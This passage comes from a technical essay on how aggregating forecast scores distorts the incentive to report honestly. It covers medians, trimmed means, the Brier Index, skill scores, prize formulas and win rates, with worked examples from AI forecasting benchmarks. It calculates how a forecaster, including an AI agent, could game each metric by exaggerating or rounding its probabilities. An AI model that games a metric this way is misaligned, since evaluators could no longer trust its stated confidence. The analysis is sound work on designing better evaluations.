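| Always certain, right 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always certain, right 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0 |
| Honestly says 95%, right 95% of the time | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

A leaderboard sorted by the median would rank the last forecaster lowest, although it has the best mean. The problem is worse with the log score. If a forecaster believes each event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 100% instead of 70% raises its median log score from −0.36 to 0 but lowers its mean to minus infinity.

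The forecaster doesn't have to exaggerate on every question. If its belief is 90% on all 1,000 questions, stating certainty on 600 of them gives about 540 perfect scores. That is a majority, so the other 400 reports have no effect on the median.

Other quantiles also reward misreporting, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the evaluator sorts the scores from best to worst and looks at the one 90% of the way down to see how bad the bad cases are. At a belief of 70%, that score comes from a question that turned out no, so it equals the square of the report. The forecaster does best by reporting 50% on everything, which guarantees a score of 0.25. In general, if the common belief p is above one half, certainty is the best report for quantiles below p, and 50% is the best for quantiles above it.

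### The median over a few questions

With a small number of questions the incentive is weaker, and it has an exact formula. Suppose there are N independent questions, N is odd, and the forecaster has the same belief p on all of them and gives the same report q. There are then only two possible item scores, and the median is whichever one occurs more often. Write P for the probability that more than half of the events happen. The expected median is

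P·(1 − q)² + (1 − P)·q².

This is the expected Brier score on a single question where the belief is P, so the best common report is P. The argument works for any strictly proper score. For three questions and a belief of 70%, P = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Number of questions | Best common report at a belief of 70% | Best common report at a belief of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 57.5% |
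| 5 | 83.7% | 59.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 84% |

Beliefs below one half move toward 0 in the same way, and a belief of exactly 50% stays where it is.

Whether the questions are independent matters a lot here, unlike for an ordinary average. If the questions are rephrasings of one another, either all of the events happen or none do, so P equals p and reporting honestly is optimal again. Real sets of questions probably fall between this case and full independence, since one election or market crash can settle many of them at once.

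The table also assumes that the forecaster gives the same report on every question, but varying the reports can improve the expected score. With three questions at a belief of 70%, reporting 70% throughout gives an expected median score of 0.176, and reporting 78.4% throughout gives 0.169. Reporting 84% on the first two questions and 70% on the third lowers it to 0.164. If the first two events turn out differently, the third question's score is the median, so the best report there is the honest 70%. If the first two turn out the same way, their shared score is the median. Both happen with probability 0.49 and neither with probability 0.09, so the chance that both happened, given that they turned out the same way, is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

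### Trimmed means

To compute a trimmed mean, the evaluator drops a share α of the scores from each end and averages the rest. The result equals the mean when α is 0 and approaches the median as α approaches 1/2.

Suppose there are many independent questions, a common belief p above one half, and a common report q that is also above one half. A share p of the scores then equals (1 − q)², which is the good score, and a share 1 − p equals q². As long as 1 − p is greater than α, the evaluator removes α from each group, and the trimmed mean is

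[(p − α)·(1 − q)² + (1 − p − α)·q²] / (1 − 2α).

The best common report is therefore

q* = (p − α)/(1 − 2α).

Once 1 − p is at or below α, the evaluator discards every question on which the forecaster was wrong, and the best report is 100%. The report exceeds the belief by α(2p − 1)/(1 − 2α), so the exaggeration grows with both the trimming and the forecaster's confidence. For a belief of 70%:

| Share cut from each end | Best common report | Trimmed mean if honest | Trimmed mean at the best common report | Ordinary mean at the best common report |
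|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.228 |
| 25% (interquartile mean) | 90% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who optimises for the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, reports 90% when they believe the probability is 70%. This gives them the same ordinary Brier score as someone who answers 50% to everything.

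Cutting the same number of questions from each end favors one direction because it removes a larger share of one outcome than of the other. At α = 10%, the evaluator discards one seventh of the questions that came out yes and one third of those that came out no. Putting the surviving shares, 6/7 and 2/3, into the formula for outcome-dependent weights also gives 75%.

The discarded losses are the ones that deter overconfidence. In a typical set of ten questions forecast at 70%, seven come out yes. Raising the report to 75% improves each yes score by 0.0275 and worsens each no score by 0.0725. Over all ten questions, the gain is 7 × 0.0275 = 0.1925 and the loss is 3 × 0.0725 = 0.2175, so exaggerating worsens the total score. If the evaluator drops one score from each end, the gain is 6 × 0.0275 = 0.165 and the loss is only 2 × 0.0725 = 0.145, so exaggerating improves the total.

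An evaluator who drops only the worst scores creates a stronger incentive to misreport. All the discarded scores then come from questions that came out no, and the best common report is p/(1 − α). At a belief of 70%, dropping the worst 10% of scores raises the best report to 78%, and dropping the worst quarter raises it to 93%. Dropping only the best 10% lowers it to 67%.

These formulas hold in the limit of many questions, but they are usable for short tests. With ten questions and the best and worst scores removed, the best single probability to report on every question is 74.6%, compared with 75% from the formula. For the interquartile mean of 20 questions, it is 86%, compared with 90% from the formula, because some samples have more than 15 yes outcomes and therefore fewer than five misses to discard.

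### When reports or beliefs differ across questions

As with the three-question median, a forecaster can beat the best common report by treating questions differently. Suppose the evaluator trims 10% of the scores from each end and the forecaster believes 70% on every question. If the forecaster reports 100% on a third of the questions, a tenth of all the scores will be 1, the worst possible, and the evaluator will discard those scores. Reporting 70% on the other two thirds then gives a trimmed mean of 0.175, compared with 0.1875 for the best common report, 75%. Under the interquartile mean, reporting 100% on five sixths of the questions and 70% on the rest gives 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the best common report.

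Trimming lets a forecaster make a limited number of mistakes without penalty. In the simplest case, the evaluator drops only the worst scores. Let c be the forecaster's confidence in the likelier answer to a question. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected loss of c(1 − c). Rounding the report to certainty removes that loss, as long as the score is dropped when the answer is wrong, and uses up an average of 1 − c dropped scores. Rounding therefore reduces expected loss by c per dropped score, so it helps most on the questions where the forecaster is already most confident. With many independent questions, the best strategy is to round the most confident answers to 0% or 100% until the expected number of mistakes reaches the number of scores dropped, and to report the rest honestly.

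Suppose a forecaster believes 90% on 500 questions and 60% on another 500, and the evaluator drops the worst 50 scores.

| Plan | Mean after dropping the worst 50 | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Honest on everything | 0.131 | 0.165 |
| Certain on the 90% questions, honest on the rest | 0.126 | 0.170 |
| Certain on 125 of the 60% questions, honest on the rest | 0.142 | 0.185 |

Both kinds of rounding produce about 50 mistakes, but rounding the 90% answers improves the forecaster's score, while the other kind can worsen it.

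What an evaluator should look for therefore depends on whether the model's beliefs vary across questions. If it holds the same belief on every question, every report will likely shift by a few points. If its beliefs vary, its reports can be perfectly calibrated in the middle of the range while all those near the top are pushed to certainty, so the average calibration error might look small. Even light trimming could have this effect on questions with lopsided odds. As noted above, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. If those prices are accurate, a forecaster who rounded them all to 0 or 1 would be wrong on at most 2.5% of the market questions, and an evaluator who dropped the worst 2.5% would hide every mistake. ForecastBench uses averages, so its forecasters don't face this incentive.

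The median is just as easy to exploit when beliefs are mixed. Unless nearly all the questions are coin flips, a forecaster who rounds every probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, expects to be right on more than half of them and so expects a median score of 0.

### Related results in decision theory and robust statistics

The closest published theorem is about people's choices rather than aggregated scores. In rank-dependent models of choice, a person evaluating a gamble weights each payoff partly by its probability and partly by its rank among the possible payoffs. A weighting function W describes the distortion. Carvalho (2015) proves in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* that such a person, when paid by a proper score adjusted for their utility function, reports the distorted weights instead of their belief. With two outcomes and positive scores, the person reports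 W(p) for the better-scoring outcome, where p is their believed probability of that outcome.

Trimming is a distortion of this kind, applied by the evaluator instead of the forecaster. Its W is 0 up to α, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 1 − α and stays there. At a belief of p, W is (p − α)/(1 − 2α), which matches the formula above for a common report. For the median of many questions, W jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. Carvalho assumes that W is strictly increasing, which a trimmed mean violates at both ends, but the proof only requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one.

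People typically overweight small probabilities, whereas trimming underweights the less likely outcome. In Carvalho's example, a person with typical weights who believes an outcome is 80% likely reports 61% when all the scores are positive and 74% when they are all negative. Trimming 10% from each end turns the same 80% belief into a report of 87.5%.

Carvalho also shows how to recover the belief by inverting W. For a trimmed mean, if the belief p and the report q are each the same across items, then p = α + (1 − 2α)q. A report of 75% under 10% trimming therefore implies a belief of 70%. But a report of 100% could come from any belief of 90% or more, so the correction can't recover the belief in that case. It also fails if the forecaster mixes certain and honest answers as described above.

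Economists already know that proper scores only work for someone who maximises the expected score. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) state this explicitly in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* and develop corrections for people's attitudes to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a substantial literature on such corrections, along with methods that stay valid when the evaluator knows little about those attitudes. An AI developer has an easier problem, because they choose the aggregate and know its formula.

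Statisticians have studied medians and trimming mainly as ways to fit models to contaminated data. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) replaced the sum of squared errors with their median, producing a method that can resist contamination of nearly half the data. For a simple regression, it finds the narrowest strip that covers half of the observations. This makes sense for heights or temperatures, but for yes-or-no outcomes with one common forecast, the narrowest strip has zero width and lies at 1 if most of the events happened and at 0 if most didn't. The Brier score is a squared error, so this is the same jump to certainty as in the median example.

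*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) studies a method that trims only the worst losses. To ignore corrupted labels, it jointly chooses the model's parameters and which data to keep, minimising the log loss on the kept data. Suppose the model can only state one probability, 70% of the labels are yes, and the method drops 10% of the data. The model will then fit 78%, in line with p/(1 − α). This is the right answer if the dropped labels were errors, but it is overconfident if they were correct labels for unlikely outcomes. The losses are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

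*A data driven trimming procedure for robust classification* (2017) shows that, under right-or-wrong grading, the optimal trimming removes every error if a classifier's error rate is below the share of points the evaluator may remove. Classifiers with 92% and 99% accuracy would therefore both look perfect after 10% trimming.

### The median of several forecasters' reports

These objections do not apply to taking the median of several people's *reports* on one question, which is a common way to form a crowd forecast and is hard to manipulate. Suppose four forecasters report 60%, 65%, 70% and 90%, and a fifth believes 80% and wants the crowd forecast to be as close to 80% as possible. If the fifth reports honestly, the median is 70%. Reporting 100% leaves it at 70%, and reporting 50% moves it further away, to 65%. If the crowd forecast were the average instead, the fifth forecaster could raise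 it from 73% to 77% by reporting 100%.

This property comes from the theory of voting. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered voters who each have a favorite point on a line and, on either side of it, like points less the further away they are. Moulin showed that wanting to prevent strategic voting justifies giving the median of the favorites a central role. A forecaster paid a strictly proper score of the crowd's forecast has preferences of this shape, and the favorite point is the forecaster's belief.

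Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, use this to design a payment rule. Paying each forecaster their own Brier-type score is strictly proper, but it rewards collusion. If three forecasters believe 20%, 40% and 60%, their honest reports earn a total of $1.84 if the event happens and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three report the average, 40%, they earn more in either case, $1.92 or $2.52.

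Freeman and colleagues instead pay every forecaster the score of the median report. A forecaster who misreports either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from their own belief, so honesty is never worse than misreporting. For every misreport, some combination of the others' reports makes honesty strictly better. Collusion doesn't help, because any change to the median that raises the payment under one outcome lowers it under the other.

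An obvious weakness of the rule is that everyone receives the same payment, however good their own forecast was. Freeman and colleagues fix this by paying mainly for being on the right side of 50% and adding a small share of the median rule's payment. The share has to be small because adding the full median payment can make collusion profitable again.

These designs protect honesty because the evaluator takes the median of the reports, without regard to the outcome, before applying one strictly proper score. An evaluator who instead takes the median of scores across different questions does so after the outcomes are known, and discards the bad scores.

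### The median over repeated runs or judges

AI evaluators often run a model several times on the same item because its answers vary. Taking the median score over those runs is harmless if they all concern the same outcome. Suppose five runs report probabilities of 60%, 65%, 70%, 90% and 95% for one event. The median Brier score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and both are the scores for the middle report, 70%. This holds for any odd number of runs, because a higher report improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't, so the middle report always gets the median score.

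An evaluator can therefore take the median over runs for each question, then average over questions, without rewarding exaggeration. Taking a single median of all 5,000 scores from the 1,000 questions would bring back the incentive to report 100%.

The harmless case requires all the forecasts to share one outcome. When an agent attempts a task five times and states its chance of success before each attempt, each forecast has a separate outcome. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the agent faces the five-question problem above and minimises its expected median score by reporting 83.7%.

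Medians over runs can also distort measures of ability, even if the model states no probabilities. *Reconciling Binary Replicates* (2025), on combining repeated yes-or-no measurements of the same thing, defines the median score as a majority vote, with 1 if more than half of the results are positive, 0 if fewer than half are, and 1/2 for a tie. With five runs, the expected median is 84% for a task that an agent solves 70% of the time and 16% for one it solves 30% of the time. A user would still see the agent succeed 70% or 30% of the time.

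*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten open models as data science agents on four Kaggle-style competitions, with three time limits. For each combination of model, competition and time limit, Pinchuk takes the median of the first five successful runs, rescales it against the other models, and then averages across competitions. The stated purpose is to avoid rewarding a single lucky run.

The median of five runs can hide up to two terrible ones. On a task of forecasting foot traffic in shops, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had a median error of 0.069 at the ten-minute limit, but the middle half of its results extended up to 0.166. Pinchuk reports these spreads and the success rates alongside the medians, so readers can find the bad runs, but the headline score leaves them out. An agent that optimised for that score would have little reason to avoid a method that fails badly one time in five.

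When several people or models grade the same answer, their median grade limits the influence of one eccentric grader without discarding inconvenient outcomes, because every grader saw the same answer. It does lose information, but this is a milder problem. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), most projects had a median grade of "Outstanding" or "Very Good", so the median alone couldn't rank them. The usual tie-breakers use the number of graders above the median and the number below it.

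### Averaging within groups before taking the median

An evaluator can also average the scores within small groups of questions and take the median of the group averages. Suppose there are many groups of m independent questions, and the model has the same belief and reports the same probability on every question. A group's average depends only on how many of its events happened, and the best probability to report is the median of that number divided by m. For a belief of 70%, the best report is 2/3 (about 67%) with groups of three, 80% with groups of five, and 70%, the honest report, with groups of ten.

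The median number of events in a group of m items always differs from its expected value, mp, by less than 1, so the best common report is less than 1/m away from the belief p. In groups of 50, the gap is below two percentage points. Each group's average includes the bad scores as well as the good ones, so exaggerating makes nearly every average worse, and therefore the median of those averages too.

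## Square roots, ratios and rescaled scores

Rescaling an average score can reward misreporting, even if the average includes every score and the weights are fixed in advance. Taking a square root leaves every ranking unchanged, but a forecaster reports before knowing the outcomes, so its incentives depend on the expected value of the rescaled score. For a curved function like the square root, this generally differs from the rescaled expected value, so an honest report may no longer get the best expected score.

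Suppose one way of forecasting always gives an average Brier score of 0.16, while another gives 0.04 or 0.30 with equal probability. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.16 against 0.17. If we take the square root of each score, the first has the worse expected score, 0.40 against 0.37, even though taking square roots never changes which of two actual scores is lower.

### The Brier Index

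ForecastBench now uses a square root for its headline number. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and answering 50% to everything scores 50%. The index is meant to be easier to read than a Brier score, since few people know what to make of a Brier score of 0.086, which becomes an index of about 71%. According to Dominus, the leaderboard file switched to the index on March 4, 2026.

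Kučinskas and colleagues call the index strictly proper because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score. A reader objected in a comment that for a single question it reduces to absolute error, which isn't strictly proper. The reader is right, and a footnote to the post contains the proof. With belief p and report q, the expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0 or 100% unless the belief is exactly 50%. At a belief of 70%:

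| Report on one question | Index if yes | Index if no | Expected index | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 58 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 |

Applying a strictly increasing function to a score preserves the order of two finished sets of forecasts, but it may not keep the score proper. An evaluator can safely multiply a proper score by a positive constant or add a constant, because the expected score changes in the same way and the same forecasts remain optimal.

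Computing an index for each question and then averaging the indices would cause this problem with any number of questions. ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root, so its distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows.

### How fast the distortion shrinks

Let B be the average Brier score over N independent questions, with a common belief p and a common report q. Its mean and variance are

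μ = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

V = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)²/N.

Expanding the square root around μ to second order gives

E[√B] ≈ √μ − V/(8μ^(3/2)).

The forecaster wants this to be small. Honesty minimizes the first term, but the second rewards variance, and V grows as the report moves away from 50%. Near q = p, the first term has slope (q − p)/√μ and the second has slope −(p − ½)/(N√μ). They balance at

q* ≈ p + (p − ½)/N.

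The approximation is poor for very small N and excellent beyond about ten questions. For a belief of 70%:

| Number of questions | Exact best common report | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 77% |
| 5 | 76% | 74% |
| 10 | 72.4% | 72% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 70.2% |

At N = 100 the misreport worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000004.

The formula for outcome-dependent weights explains the direction. A small change in one item score changes √B by an amount proportional to 1/√B, so a question effectively counts for more when the whole set has scored well. If the belief is above 50%, a yes improves the average, so the yes outcome has the larger weight. The same reasoning works for any smooth rescaling, with the effective weight equal to the slope of the rescaling function at the final total.

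Correlated questions act like a smaller N because their errors don't average out. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, and N questions behave like N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred questions with ρ = 0.1 behave like about nine, which puts the best report near 72%. A hundred rewordings of one question behave like one, and the best report is 100%. (For the median it was the other way around, and rewordings made honesty optimal again.)

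ForecastBench's actual calculation adds a step that changes the direction of the incentive. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, averages the differences, adds an anchor, and then takes the square root. Dominus found that the anchor equals the average market Brier score across the question pool, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' average difference is −0.0173, so the sum is −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

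A yes now helps a forecaster's total only if the forecaster gave it a higher probability than the market did, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate their disagreement with the market. If p is the forecaster's belief, m the market price, N the number of questions and A the adjusted average after adding the anchor, the shift away from p is about p(1 − p)(p − m)/(N·A), treating the price as known and the anchor as fixed. With the superforecasters' 57 questions, a belief of 70% and a price of 60%, the shift is 0.6 percentage points. A model with thousands of resolved questions would gain even less from misreporting.

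So the index isn't strictly proper, but on a leaderboard of this size the error hardly matters for honesty. The curvature has had more visible effects on how people read the results. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed, because the anchor had risen by 36.9%. And when Kučinskas and colleagues redrew their straight-line forecast of when language models would match superforecasters, using the index in place of the Brier score, the date moved from March to May 2027. (The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, well before either.)

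### Dividing by a reference forecast's score

Meteorologists often want to compare forecasters who worked in places with different weather. The usual tool is a skill score, which for the Brier score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score)/(reference's average score).

The reference is usually the long-run frequency of the event. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and the reference gets 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that ratios like this are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. Division, unlike subtraction, multiplies the forecaster's score by a factor that depends on the outcome.

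Take a reference that always says 10%. If the event happens, the reference's Brier score is 0.81, and if it doesn't, 0.01. On a single question the forecaster's error therefore counts 81 times as much when the answer is no. A forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 0.5%. The pull is toward the outcome the reference considered likely. Over more questions the denominator settles down:

| Questions in the ratio | Best report at a belief of 30% |
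|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 29.3% |
| 1,000 | 29.9% |

(These are original calculations, for independent questions with the same believed probability.) The figure for ten questions is still far from the honest report because there is a real chance that none of the events happens. If none does, the denominator is tiny and any nonzero report scores terribly by comparison.

Murphy concluded in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery endorse that result and reject Mason's 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper without qualification. They say his claim rests on unjustified approximations.

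The distortion depends on how many questions are in each ratio. An evaluator who computes a skill score for every city and month, then averages a thousand of them, may have only thirty forecasts in each denominator. Pooling all the scores before dividing would avoid most of the distortion, and so would using a constant denominator. A reference forecast of 50% on every question has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the skill score is 1 minus four times the model's Brier score.

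The incentive to misreport returns if the reference is the frequency observed in the test itself. The denominator is then x(1 − x), where x is the share of events that happened. The best single probability to report for every event is about p + 2(p − ½)/N, which is twice as far from p as under the Brier Index.

Skill scores can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* points out that a perfect score is often unattainable, because some uncertainty lies outside the forecaster's control. For events with a true probability of 70%, the best possible forecaster has an expected skill of only 0.16 against a reference forecast of 50%.

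### Rescaling by the other entrants' scores

Benchmarks whose tasks are scored in different units need to put the scores on one scale. TML-bench, the test of data science agents from the previous section, gives the best model on each task a 1 and the worst a 0, and scales the other scores linearly in between. Pinchuk prefers this to ranks because it preserves the relative size of the gaps between models within a task.

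If an evaluator did this to probability forecasts on single questions, the distortion would be large. Suppose the rivals' reports range from b to a, with midpoint m. The gap between the best and worst Brier scores is proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. Dividing by that gap makes the odds of the best report m/(1 − m) times the odds the forecaster believes, as long as the resulting report stays between b and a. With rivals at 60% and 90%, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 87.5%, which raises the expected rescaled score from 0.54 to 0.70. In effect, the forecaster counts the rivals' opinion as evidence even after taking it into account.

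TML-bench rescales whole competitions, where each score already averages many predictions, so this incentive should be weak there. But the lowest score still affects how much a task counts. On a bank-churn task at the longest time limit, the top model scored 0.928 and one model scored only 0.813. With 0.813 as the minimum, a gap between 0.928 and 0.920 becomes 0.07 points. If that model had not taken part and the next lowest score were 0.920, the same gap would become a full point. Pinchuk also keeps each model's best rescaled result across three time limits, which rewards variance too.

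Another method divides each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores, so the shares add up to one and can serve as chances of winning a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this biases reports toward less likely outcomes. When an unlikely outcome occurs, most forecasters score badly, so the sum is small and each point adds more to a forecaster's share.

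When a forecaster is rewarded by its share of the total score, its best report can be far from what it believes. Suppose a forecaster and ten rivals all believe an event has an 80% chance, the rivals report 80%, and each is scored as 1 minus the Brier score. If the forecaster also reports 80%, it gets one eleventh of the total, or 9.1%. Its best report is about 63%, which raises its expected share to 9.5%.

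A very confident rival can reverse the direction. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes 50% and the only rival reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster wins regardless of their own report. The report therefore matters only if the event happens, so the forecaster should shift it toward the rival's. Reporting 50% honestly gives a 5/7 chance of winning, about 71%, while reporting 80% gives 73/98, about 74%. Subtracting the average of the others' scores, instead of dividing by the sum of all scores, fixes this. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, adding 1 to that difference and dividing by n gives shares that are never negative and add up to one, and honest reporting is again best.

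Seismologists encountered a related problem with the parimutuel gambling score. Each forecast is a bet split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake", and the bets on what happened share the pot, so the payout depends on the average forecast of all entrants. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the score is improper with three or more entrants. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, one entrant reports it, and another reports 0.04%. A third who reports anything between 0.1% and 0.16% has a higher expected score than the honest entrant, because the low forecast makes the bet on an earthquake underpriced.

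### Prizes proportional to a squared score

Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. A Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Writing T for an entrant's total, the current prize formula in Metaculus's scoring FAQ is

share of the prize pool = max(T, 0)²/(the sum of the same quantity over all entrants).

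Someone with a negative total gets nothing. Under the platform's competition rules, this formula applies unless a tournament's page overrides it, and the results post for the spring 2026 bot tournament refers readers to the same FAQ. Bots compete on *spot* Peer scores, which count only the forecast in place at a set time.

In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains why Metaculus chose to make prizes proportional to the square of T. Prizes proportional to T spread the money too thinly, while prizes exponential in T give all of it to one person as the number of questions grows. Applied to past tournaments, the squared rule would have given an average of 21% of the pool to the winner and 73% to the top ten.

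The formula does reward variance, because

E[T²] = (E[T])² + Var(T).

The reward for misreporting is small for the leaders of a large tournament. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the winner, GreeneiBot2, scored 5,442 over 288 questions. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 540 for the total, so variance contributes about 1% of the expected square. The best report is slightly further from the rest of the field than the bot's actual belief. Holding the rivals' prizes fixed, a bot in this position that believes 80% when everyone else reports 60% should report 80.3%.

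The incentive is stronger in MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments that Metaculus describes as having about 60 questions and a $1,000 pool. For a bot with the same average and spread per question, about 5% of the expected squared total would come from variance, and the best report in that example would be about 81%. The FAQ calls the scoring method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions, which is fair for the main tournament's 300 to 500 questions but less so for MiniBench. Sylvain's announcement, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, correctly advises forecasters to predict their honest belief to maximize their total score, but the prize depends on the square of that total.

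Weak entrants have much more to gain from variance, because a negative total earns them no less than a total of zero. For a bot with an expected total of zero and a roughly bell-shaped spread, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the expected square of its positive totals. Manifold's *Trading tournament payouts* describes the same problem in contests on its prediction markets, where traders make riskier and more concentrated bets because payouts can't go below zero but trading profits can. It proposes adjusting profits for volatility and for how many markets a trader covered.

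### Medals and minimum scores

A threshold is the most sharply curved payoff. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent questions has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and gets a medal for an average Brier score of 0.16 or lower. If the forecaster honestly reports 70% on every question, winning the medal takes at least nine yes outcomes, which has a probability of 15%. Reporting 80% on every question lowers the requirement to at least eight, which has a probability of 38%.

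If the threshold is 0.25 instead, the distortion reverses. Honest reports pass with a probability of 85%, while answering 50% to everything always passes. More variance in the score helps a forecaster who expects to miss the threshold and hurts one who expects to clear it.

Sempere observes that prizes for the top few forecasters distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. For a fixed threshold, adding questions mainly reduces the chance that the misreport matters. With 100 questions and a threshold of 0.16, reporting 80% instead of the honest probability still raises the chance of a medal, but only from 0.2% to 1.6%. In the limit of many questions, the best common report stays at 80%, whereas the distortion from a square root or a squared prize disappears.

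Metaculus has thresholds of both kinds. It awards medals to the top performers in every tournament, so the threshold for a medal depends on how others do. It also no longer pays prizes below $50, and passes that money to higher scorers. In the $50,000 bot tournament, the minimum excludes only entrants due less than 0.1% of the pool. In a $1,000 MiniBench round, the same minimum would be 5% of the pool. A bot heading for a 3% share would then get nothing unless it was lucky, and could improve its chances of a prize by taking more risk.

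## Win rates against a reference or other models

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one forecaster scores better than another, with a tie usually counting as half a win. It ignores how much a forecaster wins or loses by, so a forecaster can often win more comparisons by misreporting. The report that wins most often is usually 0 or 100% when the evaluator compares scores on single questions, but it can be very close to the rival's report when the evaluator compares averages over a whole task.

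### One question and one reference forecast

Suppose the reference forecast for a yes-or-no question is c. Under any strictly proper score, a report above c beats the reference if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p therefore wins with probability p by reporting anything above c, and with probability 1 − p by reporting anything below it. Its chance of winning is highest if it reports above c when p is above one half and below c when p is below one half, regardless of whether p itself is above c.

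With a belief of 40% and a reference of 20%:

| Report | Chance of beating the reference | Expected Brier score minus the reference's (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.12 |
| 19% | 60% | +0.004 |
| 40% (honest) | 40% | −0.04 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |

A report of 19% beats the reference three times in five, but its expected Brier score is worse because it wins by only 0.004 when the event doesn't happen and loses by 0.016 when it does.

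An honest report falls on the wrong side of the reference's probability, c, whenever the reference favors the same answer as the forecaster but more confidently. In other cases the honest report has the best possible chance of winning, but so does every other report on the same side of c. For example, a forecaster who believes 55% and faces a reference of 50% is as likely to win by reporting 99% as by reporting 55%.

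*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI forecasters and the prediction market Kalshi on the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics with a baseline that gave every candidate 0%. The prize went to Francis Halzen, whom hardly any of them had listed, and all of them scored worse than the baseline. Kalshi had put its favorite, John Pendry, at 24%. If that was the right probability, an honest forecast for Pendry would score worse than 0% about three times in four, but its expected Brier score would be better (0.18 against 0.24). Losing to the baseline on one prize is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting.

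### A field of opponents

Now suppose there are many rivals, and F(q) is the share of them who report less than q. Ignoring ties, the forecaster beats that share if the event happens and beats the others if it doesn't. The expected win rate is

p·F(q) + (1 − p)·(1 − F(q)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·F(q).

F(q) can only rise as q rises, so the best report is 100% if p is above one half and 0% if p is below it. The forecaster can work this out without knowing anything about the rivals.

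Take a belief of 70% and ten rivals who report 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 72%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%.

| Report | Rivals below | Expected win rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 70% (honest) | 4 | 46% | 0.21 |
| 82% | 7 | 58% | 0.224 |
| 100% | 10 | 70% | 0.30 |

Adding more questions doesn't weaken this incentive, unlike the one created by a square root. The evaluator decides the winner on each question separately and then averages the wins, so reporting 0 or 100% is the best strategy on every question. If all the rivals do this, the evaluator learns only which answer each model rates as more likely.

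The formula treats the rivals' reports as fixed, but rivals may know things that the forecaster doesn't. An extreme report is still best as long as the event is more likely when a rival's report is higher. Moving above a rival who reports r helps only if the event is more likely than not, given that report. As the forecaster raises its report, its win rate therefore falls while it passes rivals with low reports and rises while it passes rivals with high ones, so the best report is at one end of the range.

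### Averages over a whole task

Many benchmarks first average the scores within a task and then ask who won the task. Suppose the task has N independent questions, the forecaster reports q on all of them and the rival reports c on all of them. If a share ȳ of the events happen, the difference between their average Brier scores is

(q − ȳ)² − (c − ȳ)².

Whoever reports the number closer to ȳ wins. If q is above c, the forecaster wins when ȳ is above the midpoint, (q + c)/2. Moving q closer to the rival's c lowers this midpoint, which makes winning easier. It also shrinks the margin, but the margin doesn't affect the win rate.

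With a belief of 60%, a rival at 50% and 25 questions:

| Report | Yes outcomes needed to win | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 13 | 85% | 0.248 |
| 60% (honest) | 14 | 73% | 0.24 |
| 65% | 15 | 59% | 0.2425 |
| 75% | 16 | 42% | 0.2625 |
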